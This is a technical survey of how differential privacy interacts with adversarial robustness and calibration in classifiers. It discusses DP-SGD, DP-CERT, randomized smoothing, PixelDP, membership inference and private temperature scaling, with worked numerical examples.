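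The private model's advantage also disappears when both models are trained adversarially. Accuracy at r = 4/255 was then 83.1% for the normal model and 75.6% for the private one at ε = 2. In the L2 norm at r = 0.5, the two were about equal, at 71.2% and 70.5%.

Networks trained from scratch gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the private network at ε = 2 had 69.8% accuracy at r = 4/255, compared with 64.5% for the normal network. On MNIST at r = 16/255, the normal network had 82.1% accuracy, between the private networks' 77.7% at ε = 2 and 85.8% at ε = 8. Robustness also depends on how well a private network has learned its task, and the DP-CERT experiments in the next section start from well-converged private baselines.

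Tuning a private model for robustness can also weaken its privacy guarantee. If a hospital trains dozens of private models on its X-rays and uses the same X-rays to pick the most robust one, composition applies to the whole search, so the total ε is larger than that of the winning run.

### A theorem about one number

Bu and Zhang also prove that a private linear classifier can be the most robust one possible. Suppose the average pixel value of healthy X-rays clusters tightly around −1, while that of pneumonia X-rays spreads four times as widely around +1. The classifier weights all pixels equally and labels an X-ray "pneumonia" if its average is above a cut-off. It learns only its intercept, which sets this cut-off.

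The best cut-off for clean accuracy is about −0.6, which is roughly the same number of standard deviations from each centre. An attacker who can shift every pixel by 0.1 in effect moves the centres to −0.9 and +0.9, which raises the best cut-off to about −0.54. The best cut-off keeps rising without limit as the size of the shift, r, grows. So if private training produces any cut-off above the clean optimum, there is some r at which no linear classifier is more robust than the privately trained one.

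The proof of that last step doesn't use privacy. Any cut-off above −0.6 has the same property, even one picked at random, and the matching r may be so large that the attack pushes the two centres past each other. A second theorem fixes r in advance. Under a condition on the data, a cut-off between the clean optimum and the robust optimum is more robust than the clean optimum, and any classifier of this kind with better clean accuracy must be less robust. This theorem uses privacy only in assuming that private training produces a cut-off in this range.

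The paper's reason for expecting this is that private training clips each image's gradient. The pneumonia images are more widely spread, so they include more hard cases with large gradients, which pull the cut-off down towards −0.6 in normal training. Very tight clipping makes every image pull equally hard. If the two classes are equally common, these pulls cancel at every cut-off, so training can stop at a robust value, but the argument doesn't show that it will. In the paper's simulation, with 10,000 examples at ε = 15, training stopped close to the best cut-off for r = 0.075. Clipping without noise can have the same effect, but it provides no privacy.

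The result is compatible with the halfspace theorem because the drawback there came from privately learning a weight for every pixel, and here the weights are fixed in advance at their best values.

### Training every layer

Bu and Zhang fine-tuned every layer of pre-trained networks to tell whether a person is smiling, using CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces. Under an attack of size r = 2/255 in the L∞ norm, a ResNet18 had about 1% accuracy with or without privacy, and a vision transformer had between 1.4% and 10.4% with privacy and 0.1% without. None of these models is robust in any useful sense, since even the best was wrong about 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, though Bu and Zhang describe the private models as about as robust as normal ones. A weaker attack in the L2 norm (r = 0.25) left the normal ResNet18 with 66.9% accuracy and the private ones with 47.0%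 to 57.4%, but part of that gap was also present on clean images.

In contrast to the intercept theorem, theory for networks that learn all their filters suggests that private training makes them easier to fool. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse DP-SGD on a small convolutional network and artificial data. Noise makes the filters respond to patterns unrelated to the label, which an attacker can exploit. The extra adversarial loss grows with the input dimension, the noise and the square root of the number of steps. Public pre-training helps less the more the public images differ from the private ones, so pre-training on holiday photographs may help little when a hospital adapts the network to X-rays.

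Papers from 2026 still treat the question as unsettled. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call the relationship between robustness and privacy open and cite the same experiments from 2020 and 2021. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) contrasts those two studies with the reply by Bu and Zhang. For pre-trained networks, most of the evidence therefore still comes from that reply's own measurements. They support its claim that private training need not reduce robustness when only the last layer is trained, but they don't show what happens when the whole network is.

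### Do robust networks leak more?

The effect of robust training on privacy is clearer. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference attacks on networks with six defences. Three were forms of adversarial training, and three trained the network on provable bounds, including IBP. None of the networks was trained with differential privacy.

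The attacker sees an image and its true label, and guesses that the image was in the training data if the network's confidence in that label is above a threshold. Half of the test cases were training images, so random guessing is 50% accurate. Song and colleagues also tried two new versions of the attack, one using the confidence after an adversarial change to the image and one using the lowest confidence that the network's certificate allows. They picked the threshold that worked best, so the results describe a well-informed attacker.

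On CIFAR-10, attack accuracy rose from 57.4% against the undefended network to 75.7% against the one with PGD adversarial training. On a small set of face photographs, it rose from 55.9% to 76.1% with IBP, the defence that leaked the most on that dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 57.1% to 64.5% with adversarial training.

The main reason is that robustness often fails to carry over to new images. Under attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 96.1% of its training images correctly, but only 46.6% of test images. An attacker can therefore alter an image, guess that it was in the training set if the network still classifies it correctly, and be right about 74.7% of the time, almost as often as with the best threshold. Adversarial training makes the network give the same answer throughout a region around each training image, which gives that image more influence on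 the weights. When the researchers removed individual images and retrained, predictions on those images changed more for the robust network than for the undefended one.

Leakage also grew with the radius used in robust training, from 66.5% at 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255.

The three defences with provable bounds did not increase leakage on Fashion-MNIST. Attack accuracy was between 50% and 53%, below the undefended network's 57.1%. The defended networks reached only 75% to 90% accuracy on their own training data, so they had memorised little. When the team trained a network with one of these defences on a fifth of CIFAR-10, a set small enough for it to fit, attack accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

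However, more leakage isn't inevitable. On Fashion-MNIST, adding a penalty that makes the network treat clean and altered images alike raised accuracy under attack from 68.1% to 78.7% and lowered membership inference from 64.5% to 51.5%. The network then leaked less than the undefended one, though clean accuracy fell by about 4 points. On the face photographs, the penalty helped less, and the network still leaked more than the undefended one. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict is fundamental.

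*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites earlier work which found that adversarial training also helps attackers reconstruct training images, possibly because robust networks learn features that look more like the real objects.

Differential privacy limits this leakage even when the training is adversarial. DP-SGD can compute each gradient on an altered image instead of the original, and clipping still limits how much one person's image contributes. The adversarially trained private model with 75.6% accuracy at r = 4/255 has ε = 2. Leaving δ aside, no membership attack on it in a test like this one can be right more than 88% of the time.

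## DP-CERT: private training with certified robustness

Randomized smoothing works well only if the network can recognise very noisy images, which ordinary networks usually can't. The usual remedy is to train on noisy copies of each training image (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). Wu and colleagues developed DP-CERT, which does this training with differential privacy.

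Training on extra copies of an image seems to weaken privacy. Suppose DP-SGD treats a patient's X-ray and two noisy copies of it as three separate training images. Each gradient can have a length of up to C, so her data can change the sum by up to 3C rather than C. Tripling the noise would restore her original guarantee, but the network would learn less. Adversarially altered copies seem even riskier, since experiments by Song and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to membership inference.

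### Average first, then clip

DP-CERT averages the gradients of all versions of an image before clipping. Let xᵢ₀ be training image i, let xᵢ₁ to xᵢ_K be its K altered copies, and let yᵢ be the label they share. One training step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (λ/|B|) · [ Σᵢ clip_C( (1/(K+1)) · Σⱼ ∇L(θₜ; xᵢⱼ, yᵢ) ) + ρC·ξ ].

Here θₜ is the current weights, λ is the learning rate and B is the batch. The inner sum runs over the K + 1 versions of one image, and clip_C shortens their average gradient to length C if it is longer. The last term is the privacy noise, where ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise and ρ sets its size.

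If C = 1 and the gradients of an X-ray and its two copies point the same way, with lengths 4, 5 and 6, their average has length 5, and clipping reduces it to 1. The patient contributes a vector of length 1 to the sum, the same as she would without the copies.

ε doesn't change because, in each step, an image can affect the weights only through its one clipped vector, which is never longer than C. The noise, sampling and number of steps are also the same as in DP-SGD, so the privacy accounting is the same. This holds for both random and adversarial copies, as long as each copy depends on only one training image. If the program blended two patients' X-rays into one copy, each patient could affect two of the clipped vectors and the guarantee would be weaker.

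Wu and colleagues took the averaging step from earlier work on making private classifiers more accurate. They don't claim any extra privacy from the noise in the copies, partly because the average also includes the original image without noise.

Smoothing at prediction time is free as well, by the post-processing rule, because it doesn't use the training images again.

The paper tests four versions of DP-CERT. One trains on copies of the training images with Gaussian noise added. Another searches for small changes to the images that make the voting classifier less confident in the correct label, and trains on the altered images. The other two also use Gaussian copies, but change the loss. The stability version adds a term that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its noisy copies, and the MACER version adds one that rewards a larger certified radius.

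### From votes to a radius

Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The certified radius in the L2 norm is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so r = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

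The formula assumes the worst possible network. If an attacker moves the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves the same distance. The winning class loses the most votes when a flat boundary perpendicular to the move separates its region from the rest. In this example, a move of 0.25 is one standard deviation of the noise, so the winner's position on the bell curve can drop from 1.28 to 0.28, leaving it with 61% of the votes and the runner-up with 39%. At a distance of 0.32 both could have 50%, so the certificate covers only smaller moves.

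Wu and colleagues estimate pA from 10,000 noisy copies of each test image and use a lower bound with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, this bound is only about 0.9993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ, or about 0.80 at σ = 0.25.

More noise raises this limit and lowers the share of votes needed for a given radius. A certificate at r = 0.25 requires about 84% of the votes at σ = 0.25 but only 60% at σ = 1. However, the network then has to classify much noisier images.

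### Results

These are the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.25, with certified accuracy at r = 0.25. All the private networks have ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not private | 94.79% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 89.74% | 3.3% |
| DP-CERT, Gaussian copies | 87.61% | 41.8% |
| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 87.89% | 44.3% |
| DP-CERT, stability term | 88.53% | 41.6% |

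Gaussian copies lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points and raised certified accuracy by 38.5 points compared with DP-SGD. The clean accuracy is for the network alone, not the noisy vote, so a doctor who uses the certified system shouldn't expect 87.61%.

A radius of 0.25 is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 0.0045, or roughly one of 255 brightness steps. The attacker could instead change a single value by 0.25.

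Little can be learned about the effect of privacy from the CIFAR-10 results for ordinary training and DP-SGD. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would have a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius. The ordinary network scored slightly lower, and at σ = 0.5 the two networks scored 9.7% and 9.8%. They probably couldn't recognise noisy images at all. On MNIST, where the noise does less damage, certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 83.6% with ordinary training, 88.3% with DP-SGD and 95.7% with Gaussian copies. Wu and colleagues conclude that private training does not always reduce certified robustness, which adds to the dispute over whether DP-SGD makes networks easier to fool.

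The table doesn't show how much privacy hurts the results either, because the ordinary network never trained on noisy images. A fair comparison would train the same network on the same Gaussian copies without clipping or privacy noise, but Wu and colleagues don't include one. The gap between 9.5% and 41.8% therefore measures the benefit of training on noisy images, and the 41.8% might have been much higher without privacy.

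Public data also helped the CIFAR-10 networks, which started from a small vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The ε = 3 privacy guarantee therefore covers only the CIFAR-10 images used for fine-tuning. A hospital may not find a public dataset that resembles its X-rays as closely as ImageNet resembles CIFAR-10. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks were trained from scratch, and Gaussian copies still raised certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at σ = 0.25 from DP-SGD's 53.2% to 75.8%.

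On CIFAR-10, adversarial copies lost their advantage at higher noise. At σ = 0.5 their certified accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 35.5% for Gaussian copies, and at σ = 1 it was 21.0%, compared with 25.4%. Adversarial copies also take much longer to make. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend Gaussian copies for training from scratch, and the stability term for fine-tuning because of its higher clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks used one copy per image and the others used two. Using up to eight on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST brought little further gain.

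### Which images get large certificates

To find out why more images can be certified for some networks than for others, Wu and colleagues took three measurements around each test image. The input gradient measures how steeply the loss rises as the pixels change, and the Hessian norm measures how quickly that slope changes. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio that a search finds, near the image, of the change in the network's internal features to the change in the pixels. If changing every pixel by at most 0.1 can move the features by a total of 2, the constant is at least 20.

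In models trained on MNIST with DP-SGD, the images fell into two groups. Most had small input gradients, but some had very large ones. Clipping probably causes this. Unusual images have long parameter gradients during training, and clipping shortens these the most, so the network never learns them well. The loss around these images stays steep, which makes it easier for an attacker to find a harmful change. Training on copies of the images with added Gaussian noise reduced the number with large input gradients.

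At σ = 0.5, ordinary training and DP-SGD left a large group of MNIST images without a certificate. With Gaussian copies, most images had a certified radius above 1.0, and the most common radius was about 1.6, the limit that 10,000 votes allow at this noise level.

Within each network, images with larger certified radii tended to have smaller values on all three measures. The Lipschitz constant was the best indicator for the private networks. The stability version had larger input gradients but smaller Lipschitz constants than the other DP-CERT versions, and it kept the most accuracy under FGSM, the one-step attack. But its certified accuracy was about the same, so a small Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself produce more certificates.

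### PixelDP

Randomized smoothing began as an application of differential privacy to images instead of training sets. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced PixelDP, which treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If small changes to the database barely affect a random procedure's output, then an attacker who makes a small change to the image can barely affect the output.

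PixelDP adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network. Let A(x) be the resulting random score for one label, between 0 and 1. The noise is large enough that, for any two images x and x′ within a chosen distance and any threshold t,

Pr[A(x) > t] ≤ e^κ · Pr[A(x′) > t] + τ.

This is the DP inequality with κ and τ in place of ε and δ, to keep it apart from the privacy of the training data. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the area under Pr[A > t] as t goes from 0 to 1. Taking that area on both sides gives

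E[A(x)] ≤ e^κ · E[A(x′)] + τ.

So an attack can't push the winning label's average score a below (a − τ)/e^κ, or raise a rival's average score b above e^κ·b + τ. The label is safe if the lower limit for the winner is still above the upper limit for every rival, which means

a > e^(2κ) · b + (1 + e^κ) · τ.

With κ = 0.5, τ = 0.01 and average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the top label's score can't fall below 0.48 and the runner-up's can't rise above 0.34, so the top label is certified. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the top label's lower limit is below the runner-up's upper limit, so it isn't certified.

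PixelDP's guarantee holds regardless of which layers come after the noise, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. This let Lecuyer and colleagues certify Inception, a large image network trained on ImageNet, at a time when other certified defences worked only on small networks.

But the certificates are smaller than necessary. With noise of σ = 0.25 on the image and average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the best choice of κ and τ gives a radius of about 0.10, less than a third of the 0.32 that the smoothing formula gives. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) derived that formula by replacing the privacy argument with a direct analysis of Gaussian noise. DP-CERT uses this newer formula, so its certificates don't rely on differential privacy.

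PixelDP adds noise to hide small changes to the image being classified, but it does not protect the people in the training data, because it trains with an ordinary optimizer that does not limit any one patient's influence.

In *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) showed that the two properties have the same mathematical form. With a suitable measure of distance between output distributions, a randomized classifier is robust on almost every input exactly when it is private with respect to small changes in that input. Researchers can therefore use proofs from one field in the other.

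### Earlier methods that combined the two

*Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (Phan, Vu and colleagues, 2019) introduced SecureSGD, the first method to aim for both differential privacy and certified robustness. SecureSGD trains with DP-SGD and adds PixelDP noise to the network's first hidden layer, with separate budgets for the training data and for robustness. It also allows κ above 1, which the standard noise formula doesn't, and adds more noise to the neurons that affect the loss most. On CIFAR-10, raising the privacy budget ε from 2 to 10 increased accuracy by 18.17% on average.

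SecureSGD's stated ε doesn't cover all of the method's use of private data. To decide which neurons get more noise, the method averages gradients over the training images. Phan and colleagues argue that this leaks nothing because the averages are used only for robustness, but the averages come from private data and affect both the training and the finished model's predictions.

StoBatch, from *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020), instead adds noise to the training images themselves. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, learns features from the noisy versions. StoBatch also makes its adversarial examples from the noisy versions, so these examples reveal nothing more about the originals. To certify robustness, it combines the robustness from noise on the image with the robustness from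 noise on a hidden layer.

Tang (2021), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness*, argued that such methods waste randomness, because noise added to inputs for robustness can also help hide the training data. His method, TransDenoiser, counts this noise towards both guarantees, so it needs less additional noise for the same ε. It follows the design of *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), which puts a denoising network in front of an existing classifier so that the classifier doesn't have to learn to classify noisy images.

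DP-CERT is simpler than all three because it needs no autoencoder or denoiser and works with standard DP-SGD software. Wu and colleagues report that at r = 0.7 on CIFAR-10, its best version had a certified accuracy more than 250% higher than TransDenoiser's, although their abstract puts the largest gain at 2.5 times. The comparison wasn't controlled. They copied the older methods' results from the TransDenoiser paper because they couldn't easily rerun those methods. TransDenoiser also fine-tuned VGG16, an older and much larger network, so some of the gain may come from DP-CERT's newer one.

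### Newer uses of the same link

Researchers still use privacy mathematics to certify robustness, mainly where a prediction depends on several sources of noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) treats the steps of an image-denoising model as a series of private operations on the input image and adds up their effects using composition.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the idea to an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the test image. In a backdoor attack, someone might add X-rays with a faint corner mark to the training set, all labelled "healthy", and later put the same mark on a sick patient's scan. The method combines DP-SGD, which limits the effect of the planted records, with smoothing noise, which limits the effect of the mark. It uses the smallest possible δ for every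 ε instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, which gives stronger certificates when different kinds of noise act together. The paper demonstrates these certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Here the noise in training also counts towards robustness, which it doesn't in DP-CERT. But the certificate applies to a vote over both random training runs and random noise on the image. Estimating that vote requires many trained networks, and a hospital that also wanted to protect its patients' privacy would have to add up the privacy losses from all of them.

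Jin and colleagues use the link in the other direction, using smoothing to protect the images people submit. They also tested it against model inversion, in which an attacker sends a face classifier many artificial images and uses the labels to reconstruct a typical face of a chosen person. Smoothing cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%. A weaker setting cut it to 21% and kept the classifier's accuracy at 98.4%, while DP-SGD had to reduce accuracy to 61.7% for similar protection. The comparison favours smoothing because DP-SGD limits what a model reveals about single training records, not about a whole class. Smoothing didn't stop attackers from using the model's answers to train a copy of it.

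### Votes are not confidence

Wu and colleagues report no calibration results for DP-CERT. The vote shares don't show whether the model is calibrated. A share of 0.99 means only that noise rarely changes the label, and a network can give the same wrong label to nearly every noisy copy of an X-ray.

A developer could add temperature scaling to DP-CERT without losing any certificates, because scaling doesn't change the top label for any noisy copy and so doesn't change the votes. (PixelDP averages the scores themselves, so its certificates would change.) Fitting the temperature on private images would require a private version of temperature scaling. The certificate would cover only the label, so an attacker might still be able to change the reported confidence within the certified radius.

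## Private classifiers that are too confident, and how to correct them

Zhang and colleagues compared classifiers trained with plain DP-SGD to non-private classifiers on seven tasks. The private classifiers had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) on all seven.

Every network had been pre-trained on other data. For the three image tasks, the team trained only a final linear layer on the private images. For the four text tasks, it fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often use for classification. These are the results at ε = 8:

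| Task | Private accuracy | Private ECE | Non-private accuracy | Non-private ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 0.090 | 83.0% | 0.079 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 68.4% | 0.130 | 70.4% | 0.106 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 75.8% | 0.154 | 82.5% | 0.035 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 82.8% | 0.166 | 86.4% | 0.070 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 85.0% | 0.149 | 91.4% | 0.028 |
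| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 86.9% | 0.130 | 90.4% | 0.089 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 89.2% | 0.105 | 93.2% | 0.043 |

On QNLI, private training lowered accuracy by about 6 points but made the ECE five times as high. In all four text rows, the private accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1 (0.850 + 0.149 on QNLI). This happens when a classifier is close to 100% confident in nearly every answer, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is then its error rate. The paper's histogram for MNLI also shows nearly all confidences close to 100%.

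### How clipping causes overconfidence

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the problem by training logistic regression on two overlapping clouds of 5,000 points each. The private classifier was about as accurate as the non-private one, but its confidences clustered near 0 and 1.

An even simpler case shows why. Suppose 100 training X-rays look identical to the classifier, and 90 of them come from patients with pneumonia. Let p be the classifier's confidence that such an X-ray shows pneumonia. If the input has length 1, each sick patient's gradient has length 1 − p and pulls p up, while each healthy patient's gradient has length p and pulls it down. Normal training stops where the two sides balance:

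90 · (1 − p) = 10 · p, which gives p = 0.9.

This is the calibrated answer. Now clip every gradient to C = 0.1. At p = 0.9 the sick patients' gradients have length 0.1, so clipping doesn't change them. The healthy patients' gradients shrink from 0.9 to 0.1, and their total pull falls from 9 to 1. So p keeps rising until

90 · (1 − p) = 10 · 0.1, which gives p ≈ 0.989.

The classifier still predicts "pneumonia" and is right 90% of the time, but its confidence is now 98.9%. If only 60 of the 100 patients were sick, the same calculation would give 93%. In this model, any majority pushes the confidence above 1 − C. This happens because clipping reduces the influence of the examples the classifier gets wrong, which are the ones that keep its confidence down.

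More data doesn't help, because the balance point depends on the proportions and not on the number of patients. *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) shows this in simulated logistic regression, where clipping biased the estimates upwards and the bias didn't shrink as the sample grew. The bias disappeared when the researchers shrank each example's gradient by an amount that depended only on its input, because both sides of the balance then shrink equally. But this requires knowing in advance how long a gradient can get. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* that developers rarely know this for complex models. They also proved that clipped training of linear models minimises a well-defined loss, though not the one the developer chose.

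### Ruling out other explanations

DP-SGD also adds noise, and private models are less accurate, so clipping might not be the cause of the overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues ran several tests to separate these effects.

On the two clouds of points, they raised C from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10 at the same ε. The noise grew along with C, yet calibration improved a lot and accuracy hardly changed. With RoBERTa on MNLI, a higher C reduced the ECE only slightly. But when they removed clipping altogether and kept the noise, the ECE fell dramatically and accuracy rose. (Without clipping, this last model isn't private.)

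Lower accuracy doesn't explain the gap either. A non-private MNLI model trained for only two epochs had 84.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.029, compared with 82.8% and 0.166 for the private one. Heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave 83.8% and 0.063.

In the same table, the non-private run with the default settings had an ECE of 0.187, which is worse than the private model's. This is far out of line with similar runs, so it may be a mistake. If it's correct, a non-private network can be just as overconfident on MNLI with an unlucky choice of settings.

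Ordinary networks usually become overconfident by overfitting. They get nearly all their training examples right, so their high confidence is justified on those examples and excessive only on new data. The private QNLI model was badly calibrated on its training data too, as the clipping explanation predicts.

The team also replaced 60% of the MNLI training labels with random ones. MNLI has three labels, so a third of the random ones are correct by chance. This leaves about 60% of the training labels correct, so confidence above 60% is unjustified for any answer. The private model's confidence was still close to 100%.

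### Fitting a private temperature

The remedy has three steps:

1. Set aside a random tenth of the training data.
2. Train the classifier with DP-SGD on the other nine tenths.
3. Fit a small correction to the classifier's raw scores on the held-out tenth, again with DP-SGD.

One way to correct an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a number called the temperature. In a two-label problem, if one label's score is 4.6 higher than the other's, the classifier's confidence is 99%, and a temperature of 2.65 lowers it to 85%. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of such corrections, calls temperature scaling probably the most widely used. Platt scaling is more flexible. With two labels it fits a slope and an offset, and with more labels it multiplies the list of scores by a matrix and adds an offset to each.

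Steps 2 and 3 each have a budget of ε = 8, and the whole procedure has ε = 8, not 16, because the two steps use different X-rays. An X-ray among the nine tenths affects the correction only through the private weights, so for that patient step 3 is post-processing. An X-ray in the held-out tenth doesn't affect the weights, and the guarantee for step 3 limits its effect on the correction. The split must not depend on the data's contents. A hospital that promises privacy per patient would also have to keep all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the split.

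At ε = 8, the correction reduced the ECE on every task:

| Task | ECE before | With temperature | With Platt scaling | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| SUN397 | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.104 | 1.0 |
| Food101 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.4 |
| MNLI | 0.166 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.2 |
| QNLI | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.4 |
| QQP | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.3 |
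| SST-2 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.8 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a 3.1-fold average reduction, which combines averages of about 3.9-fold for Platt scaling and 2.3-fold for temperature scaling. The small loss of accuracy comes from training on less data, since temperature scaling can't change which label has the highest score.

Making step 3 private barely changes the calibration error. On Food101, the ECE was 0.0539 with a temperature fitted without privacy and 0.0540 with one fitted privately. The step fits only one number, so privacy adds little noise. It also used a clipping limit of 10, compared with 0.1 for fine-tuning on text, which probably kept the clipping bias out of the correction.

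Platt scaling is less dependable than temperature scaling. On SUN397 at ε = 3, Platt scaling changed the ECE from 0.281 to 0.283, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.018. SUN397 has 397 labels, so a full matrix would have about 158,000 entries, and the noise may have been too large to fit them accurately.

### How good is the repair?

After correction, the private CIFAR-10 classifier had an ECE of 0.012, compared with 0.079 for the non-private one. But the team didn't correct the non-private classifiers, so they are a weak baseline. In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of non-private CIFAR networks from 0.022–0.063 to 0.005–0.011. The team's results therefore show that private classifiers can be well calibrated, but not that they can match non-private ones that receive the same correction.

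A temperature can't add information, which is a more serious limit. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits a classifier's loss into calibration error, which a developer can remove after training, and refinement error, which depends on how well the scores separate easy cases from hard ones. With two labels, a temperature preserves the order of the scores, so it can only reduce calibration error, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) explains.

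Suppose two networks each label 85% of a hospital's X-rays correctly. After correction, the first assigns a confidence of 0.85 to every image. The second assigns 0.99 to 70% of them and about 0.52 to the rest. Both can have an ECE of zero, but the doctor can use only the second network's scores to identify which patients need another scan.

Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy and ECE, which can't distinguish these two networks. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, 2023) studies classifiers that may decline to answer when unsure. It finds that differential privacy makes them worse at choosing when to decline, beyond its effect on accuracy. A private classifier can still match a non-private one on the cases it answers, but only by declining considerably more cases. Several popular ways of deciding when to decline also leak more about the training data. A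 method that suits private training uses only the intermediate versions of the network from a single DP-SGD run.

The choice of bins affects the ECE more after correction than before. When nearly every confidence is close to 100%, nearly all predictions fall in the top bin, so the number of bins hardly matters. Temperature scaling spreads the confidences out, so a small ECE such as 0.012 could change with a different choice of bins. The paper doesn't state how many it used.

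The correction also applies only to data like the held-out tenth. On HANS, a different collection of sentence pairs, the private MNLI model had 52% accuracy and an ECE of 0.479. The temperature fitted on MNLI reduced the ECE only to 0.354. A hospital that bought a private model from elsewhere would have to fit a new correction on its own patients' data.

Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025), in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration*, studied how several hospitals could fit a correction together without sharing their X-rays. They measured the calibration of every label's probability, because measuring only the top label's can oversimplify the problem. In one method, each hospital counts how often each label was right and wrong in each confidence bin. With 10 labels and 15 bins, that makes 300 counts to clip and hide with noise. In the other, each hospital fits its own scaling correction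 and sends it to a server, which clips the corrections, averages them and adds noise. In tests on seven datasets, a weighted version of the counting method worked best without differential privacy, and scaling worked best with user-level differential privacy. Simple versions of both could reduce accuracy when the hospitals had very different mixes of patients.

### Changing the training instead

If clipping causes the overconfidence, a developer could clip differently. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) recommends a large clipping limit, which gives better calibration with the same privacy guarantee and similar accuracy. The 2021 version of the paper proposed global clipping, which discards any gradient longer than a high threshold Z and multiplies all the others by C/Z. No gradient ends up longer than C, so ε stays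 the same. If Z is high enough that nothing is discarded, every gradient shrinks by the same factor. In the example with 100 X-rays, both sides of the balance would shrink equally and p would stay at 0.9.

The drawback is that most gradients become tiny compared with the noise. On MNIST the team used C = 1 and Z = 210, which shrank a gradient of length 2 to less than 0.01. Ordinary clipping would have cut it only to 1.

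| Dataset | Non-private ECE | Ordinary clipping: ECE (accuracy) | Global clipping: ECE (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 2.32 | 0.008 | 0.025 (96%) | 0.005 (95%) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1.96 | 0.139 | 0.200 (47.6%) | 0.033 (43.5%) |
| SNLI, ε = 1.25 | 0.130 | 0.220 (74.1%) | 0.176 (73.1%) |

For SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the team used ordinary clipping for the first 95% of training and global clipping for the rest. In the CIFAR-10 row, the ordinary private network's ECE of 0.200 is inconsistent with its reported confidence of 75.3%, if that confidence is an average. An average of 75.3% would exceed the accuracy by 27.7 points, and the ECE can't be smaller than that difference, so it would have to be at least 0.277. The 0.200 would then be either too low or from another run.

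The early version also concluded that noise has no effect on calibration, but its argument fails when ε is held fixed. The analysis lets the size of each training step shrink towards zero. With k steps of size 1/k, the accumulated noise is proportional to √k/k, which vanishes as k grows. But every step uses up some of the privacy budget, so keeping ε fixed over k steps takes noise about √k times as large, and the accumulated noise stays about the same however small the steps are. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that noise matters less than clipping, from an experiment that removed clipping and kept the noise.

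They also tested global clipping on their seven tasks. On Food101 it reduced the ECE from 0.154 to 0.102, about half as much as a temperature did, and on SUN397 it lowered accuracy by 6 points. On the text tasks it made almost no difference. (DP-SGLD, a private method based on Bayesian sampling, had a higher ECE than DP-SGD on all seven.)

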